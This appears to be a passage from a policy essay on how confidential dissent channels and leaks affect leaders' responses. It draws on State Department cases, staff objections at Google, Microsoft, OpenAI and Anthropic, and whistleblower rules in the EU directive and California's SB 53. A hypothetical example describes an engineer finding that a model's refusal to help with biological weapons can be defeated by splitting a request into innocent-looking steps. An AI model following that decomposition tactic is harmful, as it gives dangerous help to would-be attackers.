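The comparison is limited because publication at the Federal Reserve was certain, came after five years and included every speaker's name, whereas a dissent message probably won't leak. If it does, it may appear within days, while its author's superiors are still in office. Federal Reserve governors also serve terms of up to 14 years, but diplomats get an evaluation every year. The effect on diplomats should be smaller because leaks are rare, but larger because their jobs are less secure.

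### Reprisals without a leak

Confidentiality often can't keep dissenters safe, because their own superiors know who they are.

According to Bird, Arthur Purcell's difficulties in Australia began with his annual labour report, which he submitted in January 1977. Ambassador James Hargrove held it for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it "tendentious", and the embassy wrote a rival report. Purcell turned to the Dissent Channel because the embassy would not send his work to Washington. The next ambassador, Philip Alston, asked the department to transfer Purcell and, by Purcell's account, told him he had little chance of winning a fight with an ambassador.

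The Foreign Service Grievance Board upheld his complaint about his evaluation and criticised Alston for trying to stop him from pursuing it. But it refused his request for letters of reprimand against those responsible, explaining that neither ambassador was a career officer, so neither had a personnel folder for a letter. Bird adds that the board handled at least two more cases of interference with the channel in 1979 and 1980.

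In a similar case in 1994, four career diplomats at the embassy in Dublin used the channel to oppose a US visa for Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, the political party linked to the Irish Republican Army. Their ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, supported the visa. Smith then gave two of the four damaging evaluations, and they were excluded from embassy events their jobs required them to attend. The department's inspector general investigated for a year and found "inescapable evidence" of retaliation. Secretary Warren Christopher reprimanded Smith in 1996, but she kept her post until 1998.

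Merry may be another example. Hecker writes that the 1994 message permanently damaged Merry's career, although it stayed secret for 30 years. Merry's own account suggests that the trouble started earlier, in December 1993, when Vice President Al Gore's delegation arrived in Moscow expecting to celebrate an election victory that did not happen. None of its members wanted to speak to Merry, who had forecast the result.

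Dissenters may have most to fear from the Dissent Channel's managers. In 2018 Talking Points Memo reported that two officials in charge of the channel had sidelined a civil servant they suspected of disloyalty to President Trump. The National Security Archive's *Presidential Records Act Case Draws Attention to White House’s Disappearing Messaging Apps* (2018) notes that the two officials probably had access to dissenters' names. House Democrats called for non-partisan oversight.

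Purcell and the Dublin diplomats could at least appeal to the department's own rules, but it is less clear whether the law would have protected them. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that it was "untested" whether whistleblower statutes protect someone for using a dissent channel.

### Signing in public in 2025

In the summer of 2025, staff at three other federal agencies published their objections to the Trump administration's policies instead of raising them confidentially. Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) opposed the cancellation of medical research grants. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff accused the agency's leaders of ignoring science. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) warned that cuts and inexperienced leaders were undoing the reforms that followed Hurricane Katrina.

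| Agency | Date of letter | Signed by name | Signed anonymously | Early response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 9 June | 92 | about 250 | Director disputed the claims but defended respectful dissent |
| EPA | 30 June | more than 170 | about 100 | 139 employees on leave within days |
| FEMA | 25 August | about 36 | about 145 | About 30 employees on leave the next day |

The EPA told reporters that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" towards officials who undermined the administration's agenda. By the end of the summer, it had begun dismissing some signers and suspending others without pay. In late autumn, FEMA told 14 suspended employees that they could return, but the Department of Homeland Security, its parent department, reversed the decision within hours of their return.

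Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, had less reason than most to punish staff for a public letter, because he had co-written one in 2020, the Great Barrington Declaration against Covid lockdowns. NIH staff named their own letter, the Bethesda Declaration, after it. Bhattacharya did not order mass suspensions, but the NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the Bethesda Declaration's main organisers, on leave in November.

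All three groups published within 11 weeks of each other under the same president, but they were treated very differently. This suggests that the reaction depends heavily on who runs the agency, though the letters also differed in content and the EPA objected to signers using their official titles.

The suspensions at the EPA did not stop the FEMA staff from publishing seven weeks later. About 20 percent of the FEMA signers gave their names, compared with 63 percent at the EPA, so the suspensions may have made people more careful. But only 27 percent of the NIH signers gave their names, before anyone had been punished, so the agencies may have differed from the start.

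### Hostile leaders and leaks as causes of silence

In a survey the diplomats' union released in December 2025, 98 percent of respondents reported lower morale and one-third had considered leaving the Foreign Service early. Of those, 54 percent cited negative political influence at work, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The union asked Congress to protect diplomats from political retaliation.

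The next survey, released on 2 December 2026, found little improvement, and 97 percent of respondents reported lower morale. In the American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some diplomats said that reports from the field had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. They described political appointees checking up on employees online and worried that the department might use AI to capture their emails. The union's president thanked those who had replied despite worrying about "speaking up at all".

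The American Foreign Service Association's *Nearly 90% of U.S. Diplomats Surveyed Say Trump Administration Changes Have Undermined Their Work* reports that the union sent the 2026 survey to 6,400 active members and received 1,061 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. Unhappy diplomats may have been more likely to reply, and frightened ones less likely, and the union warns against applying the results to the whole Foreign Service. The fears respondents described mostly concern their own leaders. A diplomat who leaves bad news out of an ordinary report because a political appointee will dislike it would do so even if nothing ever leaked.

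The fall in dissent under Ronald Reagan also suggests that dissent can decline without leaks, since no known leak of a dissent message explains it. John Reinertson, the Open Forum's chair until 1984, told Bird that alternative ideas had become less welcome and that "fear is fairly pervasive". Michael Armacost, the department's third-ranking official, said he didn't know whether the decline reflected orthodoxy "or fear of the consequences".

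Leadership probably matters more than leaks for most dissenters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reprisal does an officer 100 units of harm. Tolerant leaders punish 2 percent of dissenters and hostile leaders punish 20 percent, and a leak adds 30 percentage points to either risk. If one message in a hundred leaks, the expected harm is 2.3 units under tolerant leaders and 20.3 under hostile ones. If one in ten leaks, the figures are 5 and 23. A tenfold increase in leaks therefore adds only 2.7 units, while a change from tolerant to hostile leaders adds 18. For a mass petition that is certain to leak, however, the leak adds 30 units, which is more than the change in leadership adds.

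But leaks can also make leaders hostile to dissent. Rubin said there had been "some hostility" towards dissent under Trump, and that leaks to the media further soured relations with career staff. In 1970 the leak of the Cambodia letter led Richard Nixon to demand the signers' dismissal. A leak could therefore silence even officers who don't care about publicity, by convincing a new Secretary that his staff are working against him. Hostility can also cause leaks, because officers who expect the department to ignore them have less to lose by going to a reporter.

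The Blinken years offer the best chance to separate the effect of leaks from the effect of leadership, because the same Secretary, who publicly welcomed dissent, was in office before and after the Kabul cable and the Gaza memo reached the press. If the number of dissent messages held steady from 2021 to 2024, that would suggest that tolerant leadership can offset most of the harm from leaks. The department could publish those yearly totals without naming any dissenters.

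## Internal objections at AI companies that became public

Staff at AI companies usually object by petition, on internal message boards or in memos to executives and directors. Some of these objections have leaked. Other criticism was public from the start, in open letters or resignation statements. A leak can reveal how leaders treated an objection they thought was private, which a resignation statement does only if it describes an earlier argument inside the company.

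Companies differ from the State Department in ways that affect the threat of publicity. A leading AI researcher is hard to replace and can quickly join a competitor, so executives have more to fear from resignations than a Secretary of State does. Companies also never have to declassify their files, so most of what outsiders know about internal objections comes from journalists, lawsuits and former employees.

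### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees raised concerns, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Many were not satisfied, because the military could still use the footage to choose targets. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology.

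The New York Times reported the letter on 4 April 2018, when more than 3,000 employees had signed it. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, though Google would still work with the military in other areas.

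Greene's reported remark is better evidence of leaders yielding to pressure than anything in the known government cases. But the "backlash" she mentioned could mean the newspaper coverage, the resignations or the anger of employees who stayed. The letter was also never very confidential, since thousands of employees could read it before any reporter did. Google was competing hard for AI researchers in 2018, so the threat of exit may have mattered as much as the press, as in Gehlbach's model.

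Google could also concede easily because it could let the contract expire without breaking it, much as the State Department could correct its child soldiers list at the next annual review.

The protest changed what Google did but did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir. The written commitment on weapons that Google's staff had won lasted less than seven years. Executives were able to remove it from the company's principles in February 2025, once they no longer feared the reaction. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win.

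### The DeepMind letter and Microsoft's Israeli contract

In May 2024, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed an internal letter about reports that Google was selling cloud computing and AI services to armed forces, including Israel's. They thought any involvement with the military conflicted with Google's AI principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate, end military access to its technology and create a body to prevent such use in future.

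Time magazine obtained the letter and reported on it that August. DeepMind's leaders had already responded at a staff meeting in June, where Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Signers told Time they had received no meaningful response. Google's public statement also defended its existing policy.

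Publicity had no visible effect in this case. Google kept the contracts, and six months later it dropped the weapons pledge the signers had relied on. The Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join a trade union by the spring of 2025.

Part of the difference from 2018 may be due to the signers' smaller share of Google's workforce. The Maven signers were about 5 percent of it. The DeepMind signers were about 5 percent of their laboratory but only about 0.1 percent of Google, which held the contracts. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, a month before the letter, it dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over its Israeli contract.

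Microsoft gave way on a similar issue in 2025. Employees had protested for months against its work for the Israeli military, and the company had dismissed several of them. In May it said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft opened a new review, and on 25 September it cut off the unit's access to some services.

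Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the Guardian had drawn on sources with information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. If so, the story changed what Microsoft's leaders knew as well as how they looked. Staff protests had already raised moral objections, and the reporters added a particular customer and a breach of the terms of service. In the simple model of the threat of publicity, this raised v, the value leaders saw in changing course. A leak can therefore persuade leaders by giving them new information, which none of the three accounts of dissent quite allows for.

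### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's treatment of departing staff is the clearest case of publicity changing a company's policy. Until May 2024, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Others had asked for more time or legal advice, and the company had pressed them to sign quickly.

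The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Vox published company documents, signed by Altman, that authorised OpenAI to take back vested equity. By the next day OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

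Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company's team had noticed the problem with the terms about a month before the first story. If he was right, the company kept using the terms after finding the problem, until a reporter exposed them. An internal review might have fixed them eventually, but it is hard to believe that the company would have contacted its former employees within a week without the publicity.

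In the model's terms, c was low because OpenAI could drop the provision without delaying a product or losing a customer. The damage from refusing was high and rising, since Vox had more documents and current staff could imagine losing their own shares. The provision had also reduced the threat of publicity for every other complaint at OpenAI, because it gave former employees a large financial reason to keep quiet.

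### Secret memos to OpenAI's board

In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, sent three fellow directors secret memos accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever later testified in a lawsuit that he had used emails that disappear after being read because he feared a leak.

Sutskever's confidential dissent memos persuaded the people who received them, and the board dismissed Altman on 17 November. The board reinstated him five days later under pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that most of the staff had threatened to leave if he did not return. After his return, most of the old board left.

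Secrecy helped Sutskever persuade three directors but probably hurt them afterwards. The board told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid, which gave employees little reason to accept his removal. The employees threatened to quit and won. An outside inquiry into Altman's dismissal later produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Employees therefore could not check the allegations even after the inquiry ended.

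Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also took an objection to directors. In a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or its most important methods. He said he first showed it to colleagues and a few executives, who mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

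OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything he thought sensitive. He also says the company told him that it dismissed him, instead of warning him again, because of a memo he had sent to the board.

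An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with an early 2023 breach and informed the board before he joined.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI could both be partly right, since he admits sharing a document outside the company. They disagree about why OpenAI punished him so severely, and only its personnel records could settle that. If he received the warning he describes, OpenAI penalised him for going to the board, which was supposed to supervise its executives.

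Aschenbrenner's security memo never leaked, and he described it publicly only after he had lost his job. OpenAI created a board committee on safety and security in May 2024 and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board in June. These steps fit what Aschenbrenner wanted, but the committee came before his interview and after several other damaging stories, so the memo's influence is unknown.

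OpenAI parted ways with three more safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting by the news site Bot Mutiny. OpenAI did not say what the information was.

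Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, thought the important question was what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes his view that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. The case would resemble a leaked dissent if the three had passed on evidence of a danger that managers had ignored, but not if they had shared product plans. It is also unclear whether they had first raised a concern inside OpenAI.

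Achiam had himself publicly criticised OpenAI in October 2025, while he still worked there, for sending legal demands to non-profit groups that opposed its plans. He wrote that he might be risking his whole career. He kept his job, so OpenAI does not punish all public criticism. However, his post revealed no confidential information, whereas Aschenbrenner and the three researchers allegedly revealed some.

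### Resignations after an internal argument

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, so he had argued internally, without success, before he made his objections public.

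OpenAI's failure to keep a 2023 pledge supports Leike's complaint. The company had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, according to a New Yorker finding cited by Tech Brew. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had much more to do on safety. The company then dissolved the team and divided its work among other groups. Publicity led to Altman's polite reply and the board committee on safety, but it did not restore the resources Leike's team had wanted.

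After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo complained about its lobbyists' influence on what its researchers could publish. In Fortune (2024) he said that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI economist Tom Cunningham made a related complaint in an internal message when he left a year later. He was frustrated that the company had reportedly become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI.

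Cunningham's message, which Wired reported in December 2025, is one of the few recent leaks of an objection written for colleagues. According to Wired, Kwon had answered in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. His answer was reasoned, but it defended the company's approach, which the leak is not known to have changed. If Cunningham was right, Kokotajlo's public criticism had not solved the problem either.

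In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware for OpenAI's robotics team, publicly resigned over the company's new agreement with the Pentagon. She had worked there since November 2024, according to *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026). *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that she objected to how OpenAI had gone about the partnership and said she was leaving on "principle".

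Altman announced the main concession days before Kalinowski resigned, so her resignation cannot explain it. He said that OpenAI would amend the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. He was responding to heavy public criticism, and in late February hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse such uses. The letter was public from the start, so its signers were not testing whether OpenAI would listen in private. It is unclear whether Kalinowski objected internally before the deal. She complained that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, so she may have had little time to do so.

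Some resignation letters describe a conflict but no specific objection. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 after writing to colleagues that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Gizmodo, which quotes the letter, received no response from Anthropic. Sharma mentioned pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave no example of a decision he had challenged. The letter therefore gave Anthropic nothing specific to correct, and outsiders cannot use it to judge how the company treats dissent.

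### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He thought both were racing to build AI that could improve itself, and that the race could end in human extinction. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) asks why so many earlier warnings had not spread in the same way.

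Coxon had talked to people inside Anthropic first, but his interviews do not describe a formal complaint. He told Time, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues, who broadly agreed that the risks were serious. Most stayed because they thought the race would continue anyway and that they could help most by making their own work as safe as possible. Their reasoning resembles the effectiveness trap that Thomson saw among officials who doubted the Vietnam War.

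A formal complaint would probably have achieved little. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He found its safety work sincere, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper that republished a Wall Street Journal report. But he had concluded that no company could build such AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's managers could not grant either, even if he persuaded them, so he needed a public audience to reach the people outside the company who could.

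Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its safety methods, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best. A serving State Department official would hardly endorse such a resignation letter. Hubinger's public agreement also suggests that Coxon's departure did not expose an opinion Anthropic had been trying to hide.

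More than 1,000 AI researchers had already called for governments to coordinate on a way of slowing AI development if that became necessary. Coxon signed their statement, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Because Amodei signed it, the statement was not dissent within Anthropic, and its publication could hardly threaten him. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI the week before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have prompted it. The post clearly drew attention to the risk, but Anthropic is not known to have changed a decision because of it.

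Coxon's comparison of his two employers supports the case for confidential argument. He said that people debated the risks openly at Anthropic but were more guarded at OpenAI. He attributed this partly to OpenAI's leaks, which he said made it difficult to speak candidly and harder to tell what executives really thought. This is one person's impression, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. OpenAI staff may also have become guarded because of the company's exit agreements and dismissals. Still, Coxon had no obvious reason to blame leaks, since he was about to criticise both companies publicly.

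Within a month, David Robinson left OpenAI. During his three and a half years there, he had led the safety team's work on transparency and the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing and limiting dangerous capabilities. He had also overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's culture was a deeper problem than any missing rule.

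Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". It released a product, looked for problems and then improved the safeguards. He believed this method made occasional failures inevitable, and that the failures were growing as the systems became more powerful. He wanted the care expected of a nuclear plant. OpenAI responded that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

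It is unclear whether Robinson first made this argument through a formal internal route. He had influence inside the company, because he wrote some of its safety rules. His complaint about culture is more telling because he presumably knew how much those rules changed what colleagues did. But executives can acknowledge a complaint about culture without doing anything specific, and OpenAI's reply did not commit the company to any new measure.

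Both men gave their names, so readers can consider their motives in a way that an anonymous leak does not allow. Some online commentators responded to Robinson's essay by demanding that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they own. Coxon, who had anticipated the question, left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

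### Quick concessions and missing cases

The three clearest concessions came fast.

| Case | First major story | Company's decision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 17 May 2024 | 23 May 2024 | 6 days |
| Microsoft's services to an Israeli unit | 6 August 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 50 days |
| Google and Project Maven | 4 April 2018 | 1 June 2018 | 58 days |

These intervals are much shorter than those after the child soldiers and Bosnia leaks, which makes publicity a more convincing cause. Executives can also act without waiting for allies or Congress. In each case journalists had described a particular contract or document, and the company could address much of the objection without giving up a major product.

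By contrast, the DeepMind letter asked for limits on a growing business. Leike wanted computing power that OpenAI could use for other work. Coxon wanted the whole industry to slow down. None of these demands was met after it became public, although the objectors were at least as well informed as those who succeeded. A company under commercial pressure may readily fix an embarrassing contract term but resist acting on a warning if doing so would delay its next model.

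Like the government leaks, these cases can't show how often private objections succeed, because the successes may never become public. Kwon said OpenAI's team had found the problem with the exit agreements a month before Vox did. If OpenAI had quietly corrected the documents then, few outsiders would have learned that anyone had objected. Companies may have settled far more serious disputes just as quietly, by delaying a release or adding a test.

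An unknown number of failed objections may also be missing from the public record, because before May 2024 OpenAI's former employees risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. The record is biased towards OpenAI, which has had many well-known departures and leaks. A company that never appears in it may answer its staff's objections well, or may be better at keeping those objections private.

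## What follows for confidential reporting at AI companies

An AI company that invites staff to report safety concerns in confidence must decide how much of each report to keep secret, and for how long. The right choice depends on why leaders respond to objections. If they respond because an ignored concern may become public, a process that keeps every concern secret forever removes their reason to act, and managers can reject an inconvenient report with few consequences. If they respond to good arguments, secrecy lets staff describe a danger bluntly without worrying about headlines, and lets managers delay a product without telling customers that they nearly released something unsafe.

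A company doesn't need to know which account is right if it can keep secret whatever people would be afraid to have disclosed, and disclose whatever makes their concerns harder to ignore. Whether it can do both depends on what the secrecy covers.

### Who reported, what they reported and what happened

Confidentiality can cover who reported a concern, what the concern was, and what the organization did about it. The Dissent Channel keeps all three from the public.

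Concealing the reporter's identity matters most for preventing reprisal. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), prohibits disclosing her name, or any detail that could identify her, to anyone but the authorised staff who handle reports, unless she explicitly consents or an investigation or court case requires it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, goes further by requiring the largest developers to let certain employees report anonymously, so that even the people who receive a report need not know who wrote it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

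A company may keep details of a concern secret because they would help a criminal or a competitor, or only because they would embarrass the company. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. A company that treats all confidential information as a trade secret can hide almost any objection.

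The outcome of a report needs the least protection, since a company can publish how many concerns it received and how it resolved them without giving names or technical details. Under the directive, EU countries that hold the figures centrally send the European Commission yearly figures on reports to public authorities, the investigations that followed and their results. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. Neither rule covers reports that never leave the company, so outsiders will still not know how many there are.

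### One concern and its public record

Suppose an engineer tests whether her company's next model will refuse to help make biological weapons. She finds that it usually refuses a dangerous request but complies if the user splits the request into innocent-looking steps. The company plans to release the model in six weeks, and its draft public safety report says the safeguard works. Her manager thinks the problem is minor, so she files a report through the internal route.

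To judge how the company handled the problem, the public needs to know only that an employee reported a serious flaw before release, whether anyone independent examined it, and what the company decided. It doesn't need the employee's name, which could help someone retaliate against her, or the sequence of steps, which could help someone build a weapon.

| Information | Investigator | Directors | Public |
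|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's name | Only if she gives it | No | No |
| Steps that defeat the safeguard | Yes | Only if they need them | No |
| Type of danger and its seriousness | Yes | Yes | In broad terms, after a fix or a deadline |
| Dates of report and answer | Yes | Yes | By quarter |
| Finding and decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, without technical detail |

The published entry could state that an employee reported a serious weakness in a safeguard against biological misuse, that the investigator confirmed it, and that the company postponed the model's release to fix the weakness. If the company released the model anyway, the entry would say so. Managers would know in advance that their decision would be published, but they could still discuss the technical problem in private.

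A broad description of a complaint can still identify the person who made it. If only four people tested a safeguard, their manager has at least a one in four chance of guessing who complained. To reduce this risk, the company could describe the subject as "misuse" instead of "biological misuse", or combine the case with others in a yearly total.

In a hypothetical example, a company's published totals might show that staff filed 20 safety reports and investigators upheld eight. Of those eight, the company fixed six problems, rejected one finding and missed its own deadline on another. Journalists and regulators could ask about the last two cases without seeing the files. A director who read the figures before publication would also have a reason to ask about them.

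This is weaker pressure than a leaked memo would exert, because a number seldom makes a dramatic story. Managers could also keep the figures low by discouraging reports or by classifying serious warnings as routine questions. An outside auditor with access to the sealed files could check for misclassified warnings, but would find it much harder to detect concerns that nobody dared to report. Outsiders could learn little from the number of reports alone, since a high number could mean either that the company is dangerous or that its staff trust the reporting channel.

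### Going public after a report fails

Conditional disclosure goes further than publishing statistics. It protects employees who take a concern to the public, but only after they have tried other routes or if waiting would be too dangerous. Leaders have time to respond to the argument in private, but they know it will become public if they do nothing. British ministers who receive an accounting officer's objection are in a similar position, since they can usually avoid a published direction by changing their minds.

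In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to adopt a version of this rule. Their statement, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), sets out four principles. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous.

Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that staff should avoid revealing more than necessary and should use a confidential process first, once the company has an adequate one. But they wanted that process to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Until such a process existed, staff would remain free to take their concerns directly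 to the public. A company could therefore expect staff to report confidentially first only if its process also reached people outside the company.

The letter gives no deadline and does not define when a process has failed, so a company could argue after a year that it was still investigating, or an employee could declare failure after a week. The principle is also only a request, so an employee who relied on it would have no legal protection unless the company had made a binding promise.

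The EU directive is law and sets deadlines for responding to reports. Article 15 protects someone who goes public after reporting to a public authority, if no appropriate action followed in time. She may report to her employer first, but that alone does not qualify her for this protection. The employer has seven days to acknowledge the report and then up to three months to tell her what it has done or plans to do. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.

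If the engineer works in Paris and reports to her company on 1 March, the company must acknowledge the report by 8 March and answer by 8 June. If she then turns to the authority, she may have to wait until about September or December before Article 15 protects her for going public on this ground. Going directly to the authority would shorten the wait by about three months, but the company would still have released the model long before it ended.

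The directive therefore lets her go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible. If the company planned to let anyone download the model, she would have a strong case, since nobody could recall the copies. If the model ran only on the company's own servers, the company could reply that it could still withdraw the model. She can also go public immediately if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or is unlikely to succeed, perhaps because officials are colluding with the company or someone may destroy evidence.

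The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, but not reports of every danger. Under the EU's AI Act, it has covered breaches of the act's own rules since August 2026. The act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the engineer could argue that releasing the model with a known hole in its safeguard would break the law. A researcher who thought the whole industry was moving too fast would find it much harder to identify a breach.

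She would also have to judge whether the company's action was "appropriate". The directive defines follow-up broadly enough to include an internal enquiry or the closure of the case. A company might investigate for two months and tell her that it found no serious problem. If she then published her concern, a court might have to decide whether the response was adequate, and she would carry most of the risk of being wrong.

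In other respects the directive protects her well. No employment contract can take away her rights under it. She may even reveal a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to expose the breach, whereas the third principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would let companies protect their trade secrets. If she sues the company for reprisal, the company must prove that it had another, justified reason for its actions.

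The Council of the EU (2019) also supported encouraging internal reports, so that companies hear about most problems first and can resolve risks early. Early resolution is the reason to argue confidentially, and a public deadline is compatible with it because a manager who finds a report convincing can still act on the first day.

### What California requires

SB 53 creates a stronger internal route than the Dissent Channel but does not provide for conditional disclosure. Its main reporting duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The internal route must be "reasonable" and anonymous. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses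 with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing.

Sharing reports with directors could matter a great deal, given that Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI warned him for sending a security memo to its board. But if the engineer files her report just after the directors' quarterly update, the company can release the model in six weeks without telling them and still comply with the schedule.

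Employees can also go directly to the attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The engineer's report about biological weapons could qualify. A report that the model would help a person carry out a cyberattack would not, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight.

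She would still have another option, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company learned that the safeguard did not work and then published its claim that it did, any employee could report a suspected violation to the government.

For anyone who thinks publicity gives dissent its force, SB 53's biggest gap is what happens after these routes fail. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even if the danger is imminent. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law. The attorney general can send a report to the legislature or the governor, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

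LawAI also questions how anonymous the internal route will be. Companies can probably work out who wrote many of the reports, especially if only a small group may use the route, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. It also does not specify who should run the route, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company rather than the reporter.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. An employee who sues must first show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. This rule helps her only if she can show that the company knew or suspected she wrote the report. A dated receipt that only she could match to the report would prove that she wrote it, but not that her manager knew.

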